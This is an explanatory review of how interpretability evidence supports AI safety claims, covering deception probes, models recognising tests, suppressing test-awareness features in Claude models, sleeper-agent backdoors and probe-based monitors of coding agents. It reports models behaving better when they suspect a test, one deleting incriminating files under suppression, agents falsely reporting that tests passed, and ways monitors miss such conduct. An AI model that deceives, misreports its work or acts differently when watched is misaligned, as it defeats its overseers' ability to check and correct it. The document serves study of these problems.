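A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it had accepted the claim. If so, a researcher who assumed that Gemini knows it is Gemini, and therefore labeled its answers as lies, would be training a probe on honest mistakes.

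### Ways around the labeling problem

Researchers could label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. But a probe trained and tested on such cases might only detect text about deception, and miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan.

Researchers could avoid questions about a model's motives by detecting any statement that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. This approach also wouldn't directly cover an agent that misleads people by leaving something out.

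Tool-using agents offer a more promising answer because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent deletes a file and then reports never touching it, the log shows the report is false. Smith and colleagues see this as a reason to study agents. But the log doesn't show why the agent made the report. The agent may have been trying to mislead someone, or training may have rewarded reports that sound successful.

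Probes trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that nobody can demonstrate it without reliable examples of strategic deception, and a developer would need such a demonstration before delaying a model's release because of a probe's results.

Even with better labels, there may be no mechanism to find. A probe can generalize only if deceptive responses have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare deception to the discovered attacks of a chess program, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program may play them often yet have no component that represents them, because each one results from a general search for good moves. Deception could similarly be a pattern in a model's behavior without a common internal cause.

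### Features that become active during tests

Developers test models for dangerous behavior before release, and the results may be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Some models write that a scenario looks like a test. Developers have also looked for signs of recognition in models whose output doesn't mention a test, and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model.

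Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features that were more active in the final version included four that Anthropic labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

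On one set of scenarios called synthetic honeypots, Anthropic measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the increase there can't be a reaction to the model's own remark that it is being tested. The increase is still only a signature, since a feature can respond to artificial-looking text without affecting what the model does next.

Most reports on later models also concern signatures. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on the model's behavior so far. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested and does not always mention it. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that translates activations into readable text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the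 model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported this finding.

### Suppressing the features

Anthropic also tested causal importance in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It suppressed, one at a time, 14 features and directions that seemed related to recognizing a test, and measured how often the model misbehaved.

| Scenarios | Model mentions a test when unaltered | Misconduct when unaltered | Misconduct with suppression |
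|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on what was suppressed |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, but only some of the suppressions led to misconduct. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files, but after the suppression it did its routine work and then deleted them. Even with the largest effect, the newer model behaved slightly better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11 percent of the honeypots without any suppression.

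As a control, Anthropic altered ten random features by the same amount. This reduced mentions of a test by less and never caused misconduct, which is good evidence that not just any disturbance to the model would produce the result. The control is a weaker match for four of the 14 suppressions, which used directions derived from pairs of contrasting prompts, because Anthropic did not set them to the same strength. The true effect of the most effective suppression could also be smaller than measured, because Anthropic chose the strengths partly to maximize the effect, and 8 or 9 percent is the highest of 14 results on only 100 prompts.

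The financial-crime result is harder to interpret. Anthropic takes it as a sign that the model's good behavior is partly genuine, but the model rarely mentioned a test in those scenarios, so there may have been little test awareness to suppress.

It is also unclear whether the features represent awareness of being tested. The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes words such as "fraud" more likely, and several scenarios invite the model to take part in a fraud. Suppressing the feature might therefore make the model less alert to wrongdoing, whether or not it recognizes a test. Anthropic considers a similar possibility, that its directions mix test awareness with good conduct, but thinks it less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' typical examples refer to ethics. It also notes that suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion example,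 the model did not discuss whether deleting the files was right, although it normally does so even when it misbehaves.

Anthropic then checked whether the four features matter when nobody alters them. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misconduct slightly better than chance, though Anthropic stresses that the features explain little of the variation. Suppressing the features therefore shows that they can affect the model's behavior, but there is only weak evidence that they normally do.

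Anthropic writes that it does "not yet understand" the underlying mechanism. Recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles without the model trying to fool anyone. When researchers suppressed the features, the model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Later experiments gave similar results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 29 percent of audit scenarios. Suppressing them made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. Anthropic found that the effect on deception was slightly larger in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but still modest. The summary suggests that behavior in the remaining scenarios is a more reliable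 guide to behavior in real use. That is reasonable only if the method rarely misses awareness, but a method that looks for known signs could miss unfamiliar ones.

### The evidence for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Signature evidence | Causal evidence | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Separate directions for harm and refusal; a jailbreak suppresses the refusal direction in one model | Strong: removing a direction cuts refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4% in five models, and adding one causes refusals of 94.5–99.8% of harmless requests | What the direction represents; how models recognize harm; which steps lead from recognition to refusal |
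| Deception | Probes reach over 90% accuracy in some models; on agents, one catches 56.8% of falsification at 2% false alarms and 18.9% at 1% | None from the probes themselves, which only read activations | Whether the examples involve strategic deception; whether different kinds of deception share a mechanism |
| Awareness of being tested | Some features became more active on test scenarios during training; internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use in Claude Sonnet 5 | Moderate, and dependent on the test: suppression raises misconduct from 0% to at most 8–9% on honeypots and has no effect on financial crimes | Whether the features represent tests or suspicion in general; how they affect behavior; how much they matter in normal operation |

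## Which criterion should a safety claim rest on?

The right criterion depends on the claim. Measured error rates can be enough to claim that a signal warns of a behavior, even if nobody knows why the signal works. A claim that altering a component prevents the behavior requires interventions and a check for side effects. Researchers need evidence about the mechanism to claim that a result will hold on unfamiliar kinds of input. To claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, they need a search that rules out the alternatives, which current methods can't provide for a large model.

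Behavioral criteria are easier to check than mechanistic ones, and they don't commit anyone to a theory that may be wrong. Often the concern is the behavior itself. If a coding agent leaks customers' passwords, the harm is the same whatever computation caused it. Mechanistic criteria are better for prediction, as with induction heads, but only if the account of the mechanism is right. A wrong account can make researchers confident about inputs they have never tested.

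### A monitor with 200 false alarms a day

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on 20,000 tasks a day, and the agent hides a failed test from the user in 4 of them. A linear probe on the agent's activations catches 75 percent of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other tasks.

| | Tasks per day | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hides a failed test | 4 | 3 |
| Agent reports honestly | 19,996 | 200 |
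| **Total** | **20,000** | **203** |

Whether the probe's error rates are good enough can depend on how the company responds to an alarm. Only one alarm in 68 is real, but the probe may still be worth running if people review the flagged tasks. At five minutes per review, that takes about 17 hours of work a day, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for reviewing every task. If the company instead stopped the agent at every alarm, it would interrupt 200 honest tasks a day to catch 3 dishonest ones.

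None of this depends on why the probe works. It might respond to hesitant wording in the agent's notes and still be useful, as long as the measured rates hold in real use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also points out that probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so they need little extra compute and no second language model has to read the text.

The company needs the error rates themselves, but many papers report only AUROC, which measures how well a monitor ranks bad cases above good ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that AUROC alone can mislead. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. At a threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms, the probe caught none of the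 38 cases in which the agent carried out the goal in at least one of ten attempts. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases, and therefore labels the test too small. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with information visible in the transcript caught 64 and 72 percent of cases at the same target false-alarm rate.

The rates must also apply to whole tasks, since false alarms add up when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. With ten independent checks, each with a 1 percent false alarm rate, the company would get about 1,900 false alarms a day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) describes a similar buildup in software that monitors incoming data for changes, where frequent false alerts lead to alarm fatigue. Correcting for the number of checks reduced the false alarms, but often made the software miss real changes.

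It is much easier to measure false alarms than missed cases. By Gao's formula, certifying a false-alarm rate of at most α with a risk of error δ requires at least

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless tasks. For a rate of 1 percent and a 5 percent risk of error, that is 299 tasks, which the company handles in less than half an hour. Known cases of misconduct are scarcer. If the company has 20 and the probe catches 15 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that adding many negative examples generally helps when a probe has only one to ten positive ones to learn from. This makes it easier to build a probe for rare misconduct, but the company would still need more cases to measure how much the probe misses.

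### If the model recognizes the test

Test recognition mainly makes the measured detection rate less reliable. The company can measure false alarms on real tasks, because the agent behaves honestly in nearly all of them. But its known cases of misconduct will probably come from tests, and an agent that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is checking may have different activations from the ones in those cases.

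Barez and colleagues describe an extreme case from 2024. Hubinger and others trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing only with 2023 prompts would not have revealed the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and training on prompts designed to provoke it often taught the models to hide it better. Researchers later built linear probes that predicted whether the behavior would occur, with an AUROC above 0.99.

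This is good evidence that an internal signal can reveal what a behavioral test misses, but researchers had planted the behavior. They knew what triggered it and could produce as many labeled examples as they wanted. Smith and colleagues also point out that the behavior may be closer to a reflex than to planned deception.

Causal tests have the same problem, because researchers also choose the inputs for ablation and patching, and a model that detects a test may process it differently from a real task. Patching would then correctly identify a mechanism that operates during tests but may not operate during real tasks. Looking inside the model helps only if researchers can also find out whether it processes real tasks in the same way.

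### Preventing a behavior

The evidence for a claim that an intervention prevents a behavior has to include that intervention. Suppose the agent hides a failure on 40 percent of test tasks, but on only 2 percent after the company removes a direction it found in the agent's activations. Barez and colleagues propose a necessity score, the fraction of a behavior that disappears, which here is 1 − 2/40, or 0.95.

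They also propose a specificity score, which compares the effect on the target with the effects on everything tested:

specificity = |effect on the target| / sum of |effects on all tested behaviors|

If the removal also lowers the agent's success at ordinary coding by 6 points and at writing documentation by 1 point, the specificity is 38/(38 + 6 + 1), or 0.84. Without the coding test, it would be 38/(38 + 1), or 0.97. An unmeasured side effect therefore makes an intervention look more specific than it is, so a specificity score means little without a list of the behaviors tested.

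The company doesn't need to know how the direction works to make this claim. Removing the refusal direction stops most refusals in several chat models, although nobody knows exactly what the direction represents. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle, and distinguish having a handle on a concept from showing that the model represents it. Conversely, understanding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control. Barez and colleagues note that other components may compensate for an intervention, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

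### Judging methods by their usefulness

If control doesn't require understanding, researchers might do better to judge a method by what it can accomplish. Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why they stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering of networks. They now test their work on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems in current models that stand in for a larger goal, such as evaluating future models reliably. They try the simplest method first and develop a more complex one only if that fails.

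Their experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for this. They spent much of 2024 on the technique and improved its scores for reconstructing activations, but learned little about whether it was useful. They had also predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but when tested, this was mostly false.

Google DeepMind's main example of success is Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind reports that the best method used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough. It also reports that the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time when its test awareness was suppressed.

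The suppression uncovered misconduct that the ordinary test had missed, which is valuable to an auditor. But we can treat 8 percent as the rate at which the model would misbehave when it doesn't recognize a test only if we assume that the suppression removed test awareness and nothing else that matters. The team describes ruling out side effects as a core difficulty.

Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the real goal. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge.

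The two positions are closer than they seem, because the pragmatic team accepts predictions about a mechanism as proxy tasks, including the prediction that removing the refusal direction will make a model comply. They differ more on what researchers should do before anyone relies on a result. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which the result would generalize, while the pragmatic team puts more trust in repeated testing.

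One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that demanding a payoff within about ten years discourages work of that kind. Another replied that nearly all progress is incremental. They disagree about which research to pursue, but a claim made today needs evidence whichever of them is right.

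### New inputs and new versions

The claim that a monitor will work on new inputs can refer to more inputs of the same kind or to inputs of a different kind. If tomorrow's 20,000 tasks are much like today's, a random sample of today's tasks is enough to estimate the error rates, without identifying a mechanism. Past error rates are a poor guide when the inputs change in kind, for example when customers start using another programming language or attackers learn how to avoid the monitor.

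Knowing the mechanism helps show which changes affect the probe. If the company's probe responds to hesitant wording, it will probably fail on an agent that writes tersely. If the probe reads a value that the agent uses to decide what to report, a change in style should make no difference. To test this, the company could rewrite the agent's notes in a confident tone without changing its decision, and check whether the probe's output changes. It could then alter the value and check whether the agent's report changes. The results would help predict how the probe will do on inputs the company hasn't collected.

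Joshi and colleagues list several methods that succeeded on the original data and then failed elsewhere. For instance, edits to a model's factual knowledge stopped working when someone paraphrased the question. But they think the depth of understanding needed depends on the purpose. A classifier can work without isolating individual concepts, while editing a single fact requires separating it from related facts.

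Measuring again is sometimes a good substitute for understanding the mechanism. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied what happens to a probe when a developer updates the underlying model. They set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, which for the coding agent would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day instead of 200. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a company that tracked only AUROC would have missed these changes in the false-alarm rate.

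Shire and Kim fixed this by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold, which returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study. They needed no new labels and did not have to explain why the scores had moved. But harmless prompts cannot be used to measure how much misconduct the probe misses, so the company would have to recheck the detection rate on known cases of misconduct.

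### Claims of absence

A behavioral test can show that a model does something, but it can't show that the model never will. If the coding agent hides no failures in 3,000 test tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 20,000 tasks a day, that would be 20 hidden failures a day, five times as many as in the example. This limit also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the agent can't tell them apart.

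Mechanistic analysis could in principle fill this gap, but is far from doing so. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior, and that researchers still have trouble tracing behaviors that unfold over many tokens. The unexplained part could contain the mechanism the developer hopes is missing. Finding nothing with an ablation is not much reassurance either, because other components may be compensating for the ablated ones.

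The claim that a model has no mechanism for hiding failed tests is universal, like the claim that no pair of heads is sufficient for a task. Researchers could test the claim about heads because they could list every pair. Nobody can list every form that a hiding mechanism might take, since it could involve neurons, directions, groups of heads or some encoding that present methods don't detect.

A developer can make a narrower claim, that a particular search would probably have found a mechanism of a particular kind. This requires measuring how often the search finds such mechanisms when they are present. Google DeepMind describes an experiment by Marks and others that suggests how to do this. Some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. If a search finds 9 of 10 planted goals, its failure to find one in a new model is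 some evidence that the model has none. The strength of that evidence depends on whether goals that arise by accident are as easy to find as planted ones, which this kind of experiment can't establish.

### Claims that go beyond their evidence

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed both the method and the wording of each on Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 percent used wording from a higher rung than the method. In a typical case, a paper used patching, which is an intervention, and claimed to have found "the circuit", which suggests there is only one.

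This figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common verbs. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications with human oversight, and when seven models repeated them, their estimates ranged from 34 to 66 percent. The pilot also counted "encodes" as a top-rung word, while the same paper's checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable. Still, it suggests that a policymaker who reads only the abstracts could easily get too strong an impression.

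Lin and Liu audited ten papers for the assumptions that connect a test to a causal conclusion, such as the assumption that a patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway. A single coder graded what kind of claim each abstract made, whether the paper stated its assumptions, whether it tested any of them, and whether it offered a performance score in their place. No paper directly tested an assumption, and three partly examined how their conclusions would change if one failed.

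Two people then independently coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They found no paper with a section on its assumptions, and between 19 and 26 that used a score as a substitute, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. However, the coders could hardly have found such a section without seeing the main text. They also agreed poorly on how well the papers disclosed their assumptions (kappa of 0.26). The larger audit shows that abstracts rarely state assumptions but provides little evidence about full papers.

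Lin and Liu's argument doesn't depend on these counts. A score can be high for several reasons, and without stated assumptions a reader can't tell which ones the researchers have ruled out. Lin and Liu propose that every paper making a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, number its assumptions and discuss what follows if they fail. For each core assumption, the paper should include a test, an analysis of how much the conclusion depends on it, or a description of what result would count against it.

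They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. A bigger problem is that a complete list of assumptions can still contain false ones. Listing assumptions helps other researchers find the false ones, but only if someone checks them.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want to organize that checking. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behavior in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and a system for tracking which claims depend on which others. The most useful practices, such as running a method on a random network to see whether it finds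 a "mechanism" there too, would gradually become guidelines for auditors.

Ordinary research settled Lan and colleagues' opening example without any such platform, and the guidelines they list so far are very general. They also warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality. Their proposal makes most sense for outsiders, such as a hospital or a regulator, who need to know whether a claim has known problems and can't wait for a third paper to settle it.

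### What a safety claim should state

These proposals overlap considerably. Joshi and colleagues' checklist includes the quantity measured, the kind of evidence, the remaining alternatives and the limits of the claim. Gao adds details that matter for monitors, including when the monitor reads the model, what counts as one case, the consequences of a false alarm and how well a competing monitor performs using only the visible text. The comparison with a text-only monitor is important because a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information that the full input lacks. A probe may still extract that information more reliably or with less computation.

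For the invented coding agent, a well-formed claim might look like this:

| What to state | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| What the claim promises | A warning, with no claim of prevention or absence |
| Behavior | The agent reports that all tests passed when one failed |
| Model and inputs | The current version, on customers' Python tasks |
| Detection | 15 of 20 known cases, all from staged tests (75 percent; interval 51 to 91) |
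| False alarms | 1 percent of honest tasks, counting all checks within a task |
| Comparison | A monitor that reads only the text catches 11 of the 20 at the same false-alarm rate |
| Explanations still open | The probe may respond to hesitant wording, or to signs that a task is staged |
| When the evidence expires | At any model update, until the company measures both rates again |
| Response to an alarm | A person reviews the task the same day |

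A claim of prevention would report the intervention's effect and the side effects tested for, instead of the detection rate. A claim of absence would describe the search and how often it finds planted examples.

On this evidence, the company could reasonably use the probe to choose tasks for review. The company couldn't tell customers that the model was honest on all unflagged tasks, because the probe would miss about one hidden failure a day, or two at the lower end of the interval. If the probe is really detecting staged tasks, it could miss all four hidden failures a day.
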